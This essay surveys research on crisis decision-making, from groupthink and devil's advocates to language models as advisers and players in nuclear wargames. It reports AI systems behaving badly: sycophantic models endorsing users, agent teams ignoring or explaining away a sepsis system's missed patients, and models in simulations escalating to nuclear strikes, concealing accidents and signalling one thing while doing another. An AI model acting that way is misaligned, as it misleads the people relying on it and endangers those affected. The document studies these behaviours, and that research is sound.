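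Janis relied on case studies and did not write about experiments or surveys, according to an article in The Psychologist. Others have since run experiments. Matie Flowers found in 1977 that teams with domineering leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, while team closeness made no difference. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, valued groupthink theory mainly for the research it had inspired and called the evidence small but growing. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

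Documents and memoirs that appeared over the following decades also weaken Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs. They suggest that Kennedy judged his options mostly by their political consequences and wanted to avoid looking weak. More open discussion would not have removed that motive. Groupthink theory is still useful as a list of problems that can arise in a meeting, but it is a poor guide to how often those problems cause a disaster.

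### Groups and hawkish biases

Even a group that debates freely can correct a bias only if some of its members do not share it. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments to test whether groups reduce the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon described. The tasks tested whether participants discounted an opponent's offers, gambled to avoid a loss, and assumed that an opponent's harmful act was deliberate. Some participants decided alone, some in groups with a leader and some in groups of equals.

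Both kinds of group were about as biased as individuals. Diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. One of the researchers, Carly Wayne, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making". Kertzer added that advisers would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after the invasion of Ukraine went badly.

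The participants had no staff or expertise, and they did not have a week to change their minds, so a real cabinet might do better. It might also do worse, because leaders choose their own advisers. Kertzer and other colleagues have studied 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. According to a summary from the Center for Political Studies (2022), they argue that advisers' inclination to use force affects what the country does. Allison had instead emphasised the office an adviser holds, in the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit". If inclination matters too, an AI adviser that leaned towards force or restraint could shift policy as a human one does, and it would push every department that used the same model in the same direction.

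### Arranging for disagreement

Alexander George proposed in 1972 that presidents use the disagreements that already exist within their governments. In his system, called multiple advocacy, departments with different views argue them in front of the president, who then chooses. A neutral manager, such as the national security adviser, makes sure each side has enough information, staff and skill to make its case, and finds someone to argue for any neglected option.

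Such a system might have exposed the Air Force's error sooner, because another department could have asked its own experts about the missiles. ExComm worked in such secrecy that its members had little help from their staffs. George warned in 1986 that secrecy makes outsiders less likely to scrutinise a department's preferred plan. He also thought that rival departments could remind a stressed leader of interests that a small group had forgotten. But departments also compete for money and control, as the CIA and the Air Force did over the spy planes. Multiple advocacy also takes time, so it could work in a crisis that allows a week of argument but could hardly work in the minutes after a missile warning.

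A quicker method is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. George doubted that this had worked well in foreign policy. Officials who objected to the Vietnam War found that colleagues tolerated them as long as they stayed predictable. Janis reports that President Johnson greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

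Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest why an objection is less effective when people know the objector was assigned to make it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which people discussed how much compensation somebody should receive. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some sessions, another person argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The scripted arguments were identical in both cases. The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter did more to broaden their thinking.

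In a follow-up study, sincere dissent also produced more and better solutions than a devil's advocate, even when the group knew the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups tended to look for information that supported their first preference. Real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity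 in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate examined their assumptions better than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer to finish.

### Language models in the role

Schlesinger kept quiet partly because objecting was awkward. A language model has no friendships or career to protect, and it can prepare the case against a plan in seconds. Researchers have begun to test whether groups benefit from having a model argue against their plans.

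In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 48 people worked in twelve groups, each with three senior members and one junior. Every group made decisions both with and without a language model that argued against the prevailing view. Members were significantly more satisfied with the discussion and the result when they used the model, and the juniors gained most. One junior said it helped that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants thought the model had only a subtle effect on their decisions, and another junior preferred to save the effort if the outcome would be the same. Satisfaction is also a doubtful measure of a dissenter's value, because the consensus groups in the 1986 study were the most satisfied and made the worst recommendations.

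Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring accuracy. In their randomised experiment, groups made judgements with recommendations from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. A separate language model played devil's advocate, arguing against either the recommendation or the group's majority. There was some evidence that groups became better at telling when to rely on the recommendation if the model argued against it. The model did not usually add much to people's workload.

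A language model can also change firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But each person talked to the model alone, with no colleagues to defend the theory. The researchers also knew which side the model should take, whereas in a crisis nobody can tell a model in advance whether the rival government is bluffing.

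### Agreement on demand

An adviser's verdict is useful only if it depends on the merits of the plan. Suppose a plan has an even chance of being sound, and an honest adviser approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of bad ones. This adviser's approval raises the chance that the plan is sound to 75%. If an adviser approves 90% of sound plans and 80% of bad ones, approval raises the chance only to about 53%. A devil's advocate who objects to everything leaves it at 50%, although the facts in the objection may still help. One reason sincere dissent carries more weight may be that a sincere dissenter would have supported a better plan.

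Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, can make an AI adviser approve nearly everything. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated those answers as better. A leader in a dispute with another government could easily prefer a sycophantic adviser too.

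Developers can reduce a model's sycophancy. An official can also order it to disagree, but colleagues will then know that it is only following instructions. It might be better to ask the model for its estimate before telling it what the leader prefers, and to let it approve a plan when it finds nothing wrong. Its objections would then be closer to sincere dissent. It is uncertain whether people would respond to them as they do to those of a human with convictions, because Nemeth's participants were reacting partly to the dissenter's courage and sincerity.

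### An adviser without allies

An AI model can't put pressure on a leader the way a senior official can. In 1914 five British ministers could slow the move to war by threatening to resign. McNamara's support for the blockade mattered in 1962 because he ran the department that would carry it out. A leader who dislikes a model's answer can ignore it without risking a public resignation. Some officials may trust a model too much, but its unwelcome objections are probably the easiest kind of advice to ignore.

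The model's advice also depends on who writes its instructions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose the best of several applicants, and a model sometimes acts as devil's advocate. It must identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words. It may not invent facts, judge which qualities matter most or reveal what kind of intervention it is making. These rules are sensible for an experiment. In a government, similar rules would let a chief of staff decide which assumptions the adviser may question, and the people in the meeting might never see the rules.

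Rusk had to withhold three officials' objections himself, and historians later found out. A mindguard who controlled an AI adviser could keep objections from arising by leaving a file out of its data or adding a line to its instructions. A government could guard against this by letting several departments run their own advisers and showing everyone the instructions, which would be a version of multiple advocacy. But if all the advisers used the same model, they might make the same mistake, and their agreement would look more convincing than it should. An adviser that relied on the Air Force's files in 1962 would have classed the missiles as mobile, regardless of who wrote its instructions.

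### When every member of the team is a machine

Governments may also use teams of AI agents that divide a job among themselves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents.

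Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies would behave.

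Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that labelled these behaviours was given the outcome of each run. The link was weaker on the news task.

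Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, although results were uneven for two of the five models. Adding a written statement of the safety goals raised the gain to about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

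Unlike a devil's advocate, the safety lead had the authority to fix what it found. Crisis staffs have needed such a role before. During the Cuban missile crisis, nobody with the power to stop the routine air-sampling flights was checking whether they still made sense, and one of the planes strayed over the Soviet Union. A team of AI agents could repeat the mistake if one tracked ships, another drafted messages to the enemy and a third updated target lists, but none was responsible for how these tasks fitted together.

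In the sepsis task, the safety lead had a clear definition of safety: catching more sick patients at a higher cost. A crisis team's safety lead would first have to judge whether firmness or restraint was safer against its particular opponent.

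## Machines in place of human players in the same games

The most direct way to learn what machines would change in a crisis is to give people and machines the same game and compare their choices. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with national security experts and language models. It also cites John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, which compares two games at the RAND Corporation in the mid-1950s, both played by people. *Human vs. Machine*, however, cites the study as a precedent in which computer models replaced human players in early American wargames and play became more "rational" but also more nuclear.

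### People asked to play like computers

RAND's mathematicians built the first of these games in 1954. Over two weeks, the players jointly ran nineteen countries. They traded five commodities, made alliances, sabotaged each other's economies and fought with conventional or atomic weapons, all under fixed rules. The designers wanted a repeatable test of strategies, so they tried to keep the players' own judgement out of it. One designer, Olaf Helmer, described the human player as "something like an analogue computer", which takes in information and produces decisions.

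RAND's social scientists thought this game was unrealistic and built a rival game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region acted as governments, and three senior diplomats joined them for the last round. Players could try anything the referees considered plausible. Moves were secret, though the referees could leak part of a move, or false information about it, to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

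Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that its players felt "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. The surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral argument against nuclear weapons.

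Emery argues that the second game's realism engaged the players' emotions, and that this made them show restraint. If fear of retaliation had been enough, it should have restrained the mathematicians' players too. But the mathematicians' rules may also explain the difference. In their table of bomb damage, a first attack usually destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population. A country that had already been attacked that year could usually destroy only 30% of its attacker's capital and 15% of its population in reply. A player who understood the rules would therefore have had a reason to strike first, even without feeling any emotion.

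The games also differed in who played, how much each side could see and whether a referee could reject a move. Emery accepts that nobody knows for certain why players in the mathematicians' game used the bomb so readily. They may not have taken the game seriously, or may have wanted to test its limits. RAND recorded the whole game, but Emery found no machine at RAND that could play the recordings.

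The social scientists' format later spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where nearly two-thirds of 77 players reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. This supports Emery's claim that such games affect players emotionally, but there is no similar figure for the mathematicians' game. The archive is therefore good evidence that a game's design affects nuclear use, weaker evidence that emotion was the reason, and no evidence about machines. RAND later automated players. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a system for studying conventional and nuclear strategy in which software could replace any or all of the players.

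### Experts and language models near Taiwan

In Lamparth and colleagues' game, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan and fire on one of its helicopters. Each team plays senior officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, the team chooses orders for opening fire and decides whether to use a new AI defence system, which can pick targets and, if the team allows it, fire without human approval. In the second move, whatever the team recommended, the system has killed Chinese crew members and the team chooses a response. The two moves offer 21 actions, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion.

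The researchers recruited 214 national security experts to play the game in 48 teams. They then ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In each run, one model wrote a conversation among six officials and then stated the team's choices. Each version of the test had 80 runs.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts (of 21) | Chance of an aggressive second move after a restrained first move |
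|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

A match here means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The experts' 65% is also uncertain by about 14 points either way, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them on this measure. Lamparth and colleagues used "aggressive" broadly, applying it to attacking China, deterring it, and gathering foreign intelligence.

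The models' individual choices did not consistently lean towards war. All three were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, provided a human decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most choices, yet it was the most willing of the three to fire on Chinese vessels.

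GPT-3.5 also fired on them more often, by about 17 percentage points, when its instructions included the president's priorities. One of those priorities was to avoid escalation, but it ranked below protecting American lives, which may explain the increase. The same priorities made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire. All the human teams received the priorities, so the experiment cannot show whether the priorities affected people in the same way.

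The models' conversations differed from the experts'. Each imaginary official usually spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. Telling the models to include more disagreement did not help. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". It resembles groupthink, but a single model was writing all the parts, so no official was suppressing a doubt to stay on good terms with colleagues.

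Even so, the discussions affected the decisions. Without any discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. Longer discussions brought both models closer to the experts' level of aggression and made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. A government using one of these models could have made the advice it received more aggressive just by asking the model to write out a debate first.

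Describing the officials' characters, by contrast, did not significantly change any model's choices, even when the researchers described everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or, in other runs, as an aggressive sociopath. These models would therefore have been useless for predicting how a particular leader might act, and assigning them a cautious character would not have made them cautious.

The experts and the models had the same briefing and the same options, so the scenario itself cannot explain the differences between them. But the game left out much of what makes a crisis dangerous. It had no live opponent, the first move had no effect on the second, and, as Jensen and colleagues point out, there were no nuclear options. The designers also made sure that no choice was clearly best, so a model that departed from the experts had not necessarily made an error. A perfect match would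 not have shown good judgement either, given how overconfident Friedman found national security officials to be.

### When the opponent can respond

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a smaller game from December 2023 that did have a live opponent. Nine people, several of them former national security officials, played a committee of the US National Security Council. GPT-4 separately played the same nine posts. The scenario was adapted from a Stanford game about Taiwan, and staff at George Mason University played China against each committee in turn. The options included tactical and strategic nuclear strikes, but neither committee recommended one.

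The game began with an American destroyer broken down near Taiwan and Chinese vessels keeping help away. The human committee ordered the fleet to reach the ship, with lethal force if necessary. GPT-4 ordered the fleet to use force only in defence and to keep talking to the Chinese. When China threatened trade routes, the committee prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait and approved a covert cyberattack on Chinese jamming. GPT-4 preferred diplomacy, better cyber defences and limited sanctions.

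China's players backed down against the human committee, which they had judged more willing to fight than GPT-4. When they faced GPT-4, they invaded Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself.

The human committee had decided not to defend the islands because it thought they were indefensible, and had told China only that taking them would be a significant escalation. China's players overestimated the committee's resolve, which is partly why it did better than GPT-4. GPT-4 had recommended preparing a rapid military response in case China moved on the islands, but its earlier restraint had already led China's players to underestimate its resolve.

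This fits the deterrence model, in which conciliation encourages a state that is looking for an opportunity. Against a frightened China, the human committee's threats might have started the war they were meant to prevent. A single game is also weak evidence. Americans played China, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 had only the job titles of the officials it was playing, and it did not answer many of the organisers' questions.

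GPT-4 looked more useful as an adviser. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a public information campaign that the human committee had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them. But GPT-4 kept putting the safety of American personnel first after the destroyer was repaired, while the human players turned to keeping the strait open and ending the crisis.

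### Newer models against students

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models from early 2026 with students at American universities in four classroom exercises: crises in the Middle East, the Arctic and around Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and, in every round, chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six. The models received the same reading material and menus. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

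| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice as the students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly exceeded that range in the first round, but none did in the second. The models agreed with the students most often in the wildfire scenario and least often in the Arctic crisis, one of the contests between rival states.

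The fall in the second round may be due more to the design of the test than to the models. The students learned the results of the first round and discussed them before choosing again. Each model had to choose for both rounds at once, so it had no first-round results to respond to. It also had to choose for every country in the exercise, including rivals, whereas each group of students had to guess what the others would do. A second group of students might not have agreed with the first very often either.

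Solopova and colleagues also rated how severe each action was, on a six-level scale. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, which suggests that the scenarios caused much of the increase. Yet the models' explanations stayed mild. Stability and de-escalation were the most common main theme, in about a third of the explanations, and the models rarely justified an action as a way to overpower a rival. An official who read only the explanations could have missed how far the actions had escalated.

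### A model in the enemy's chair

Some wargamers want models to play the opponent, because human experts are expensive and hard to schedule. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers faced a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by then. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. In response, some attachés wanted to keep pressing while others urged restraint.

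The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised these tactics, but several thought the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step or tried the repeated games of chicken that one specialist associated with Moscow. Wolfe says this was probably because the instructions penalised escalation and because language models tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers. The instructions also described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. No human team played Russia in the same game, so nobody can say whether people would have been more convincing.

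Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when language models play wargames, the results are evidence about the models and not about how people behave in a conflict. This is a serious objection to using a model to predict what Moscow would do, though not to using such games to study AI delegates. Officers who practised only against this version of Russia would learn to expect an opponent that always stops short of open conflict, and could carry that expectation into a real crisis.

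## Language models as rival nuclear leaders

If both governments in a crisis relied on AI delegates, the delegates would face each other. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early test of this situation. They simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with a copy of the same model running each country. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident.

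Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations from each starting point with each of five models, all now very old. Every model escalated early, even when there had been no incident, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end. The simulated countries also kept building up their forces. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps.

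GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up only about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but with eight countries acting for two weeks, that meant about one strike per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, launched about 20 per simulation and once explained: "We have it! Let's use it." Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), cites this gap as evidence that such training matters. But GPT-4-Base also hadn't learned to follow instructions, so some of its strikes may have come from confusion about the task.

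### A game with room for bluffing

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a game that shows more about how models misread each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other has a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for taking risks.

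On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It next chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned what the other had signalled and done only after the turn.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten nuclear steps. The software gave each option a number, but the models saw only the written descriptions. Complete surrender was −95, all-out conventional war 100, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

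The side that chose the higher number usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Such rules may themselves encourage escalation. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of escalation in these kinds of games is still unknown.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

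### How often the models went nuclear

At least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached the level of threatening enemy cities in 16 (76%). The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
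| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), seems to describe a milder result, because nuclear signalling covers alerts, deployments and threats, all of which a model can do without firing anything. In the study, both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold, also in 95%. The press release gives both figures, but its headline uses the first.

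The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. It counts every choice numbered 450 or above, including threats against cities, which rank above a tactical strike on the ladder but involve no explosion. Payne mentions three cases where a state made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the figure counts them as nuclear use even though none occurred.

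Strategic nuclear war, the top rung (1,000), occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports warned that the opponent was about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule raised it to 1,000.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study's chart still counts these two wars under GPT-5.2. The objection is fair if the chart is meant to show the model's choices, but it matters less for judging how dangerous such a crisis would be. A final warning is one rung below all-out war, so any accident at that point would start one. In Schelling's theory, this kind of danger makes brinkmanship effective.

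### No concessions

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. They sometimes reduced the violence, but their most conciliatory step was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder for the models than escalation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

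Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made opponents back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents moved to a lower rung 25% of the time. When the action was at the level of tactical use, the rate was 18%, and in a narrower count, opponents did so in 4 of 28 cases. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives the 25% figure for tactical use, but in the full study that figure also covers alerts and threats. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents moved down after conventional attacks. If they did so only 10% of the time, the nuclear actions would have had some effect.

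Gemini used something like Nixon's madman strategy. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, and its private reasoning described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. The idea may have come from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Gemini won only four of its twelve games against the other models, which fits McManus's finding that a reputation for madness usually does not help.

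### What the models got wrong about each other

Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent actually did.

| Model | Average error (points) | Average lean (points) | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

The same difference in points can represent very different amounts of escalation. A hundred points separate a return to pre-crisis positions from all-out conventional war, but also separate a threat against cities from a final warning. An average error of 85 points can therefore be a serious misreading at the bottom of the ladder and a trivial one at the top.

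GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponents would go, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Claude had almost no bias in either direction but still made large errors. Its forecasts that were too low missed by an average of 172 points. An adviser without bias can therefore still fail to predict an attack.

The table does not show which model was the best forecaster, because the models faced different opponents. Claude often had to predict GPT-5.2, whose actions matched its signals 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 often had the harder task of predicting Claude. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its actions numbered from 200 to 500 went beyond its signals in 70% of cases.

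GPT-5.2 inferred from this pattern that Claude either could not foresee how others would read its moves or could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 judged Claude by its own restraint and consistency, and so did not consider that Claude might be deliberately going further than it had signaled. Khrushchev had misjudged Kennedy in the same way before the Cuban crisis.

Accidents led to more misreading. They happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne sees as an example of the fundamental attribution error. In one game, GPT-5.2 responded to an accident of Claude's by describing Claude as biased towards escalation. That was a reasonable guess, because Claude often deliberately went further than it had signaled. Claude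 might also have gained little by explaining, because it could have made the same claim about a deliberate escalation.

### A deadline at turn 20

Nine of the games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

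One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how the change left opponents unprepared. The scenario had a 20-turn limit, and the instructions warned each side that the other wanted to overthrow its government. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a direct nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive.

On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 often did less than it said and would fear Gemini's far stronger nuclear forces. But GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, had only two turns left, and expected Gemini to launch a larger nuclear attack of its own. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes on forces in the disputed territory and explicitly ruled out hitting population centres. The accident rule then turned the strikes into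 strategic nuclear war, and the game ended.

Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The evidence for a deliberate trick is weak. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the strikes it chose, but that signal was not visible to Gemini until the next turn. GPT-5.2's stated reasons were the deadline and the attack it expected, not deception. Gemini had assumed that GPT-5.2's past behaviour would continue, although the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose.

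In two other games, the losing model wrote about the danger but predicted a milder move. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, then predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 issued a final warning, which an accident turned into strategic war. In the other game, Claude had a large lead on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

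The format of the forecasts may explain part of this failure. Each model had to forecast a single move and give a confidence level. A model that assigned a 30% probability to a nuclear attack and 70% to a milder move would have been correct to forecast the milder move. Its mistake would then have been to leave itself exposed to the 30% risk of a nuclear attack.

### Why deadlines make attack more attractive

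A deadline can make an attack worthwhile without making anyone angrier or more frightened. Suppose a losing state cares only about avoiding defeat. It has a 10% chance each turn of recovering by conventional means, while a nuclear strike would give it a 50% chance of avoiding defeat. With 20 turns left, it should wait, because it has about an 88% chance of recovering before the deadline. By the last turn that chance has fallen to 10%, so it should strike.

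In practice, holding back while it was behind never improved GPT-5.2's position in the open-ended games. Its restraint did not keep those games peaceful either. The only game in the tournament in which nobody crossed the tactical threshold was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. In the others, opponents learned that they could escalate safely, much as China's players did when they faced GPT-4 over Taiwan.

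Payne acknowledges that comparing the two kinds of game cannot isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios also differed. Several of those with deadlines involved graver dangers, such as the fall of the government or an imminent nuclear attack. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the software did not enforce the deadline. This closer comparison suggests that the deadline itself had some effect.

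### Copies of the same model

Two governments might buy the same AI system and hope that delegates who reason alike will understand each other. When a model played itself in Payne's tournament, the result depended on the model. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear rungs on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. One copy was close to defeat on turn 5 and concluded that it could not win a conventional war. On turn 7 it won by threatening its opponent's cities, while the other copy threatened only military forces. Gemini's game against itself reached the nuclear rungs on the first turn and lasted nine turns.

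GPT-5.2 played itself for the full 40 turns. Neither copy went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one of them was slowly losing territory.

The two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, and Payne concludes that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. But the copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible and hardly escalated, so what a side has shown itself willing to do may matter more than whether its opponent believes its threats. Each model played itself only once, and Claude and GPT-5.2 did so in different scenarios. A better comparison is the game between Claude and Gemini in the scenario where GPT-5.2 played itself, which tested whether a state would stand by its allies. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in that game, which lasted 16 turns.

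### Why did the models show so little restraint?

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". One of the study's two explanations is that models lack the fear and horror that may help restrain people. The models' instructions included a reminder of how devastating a nuclear war would be, yet their reasoning showed little sign of horror.

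Alternatively, people may be less restrained than they seem. No leader has yet had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing everything to another great power, so the taboo may never have faced a real test. Nuclear use by human teams in the professional Taiwan games gives this some support, though those games differed too much from Payne's to compare their rates of nuclear use.

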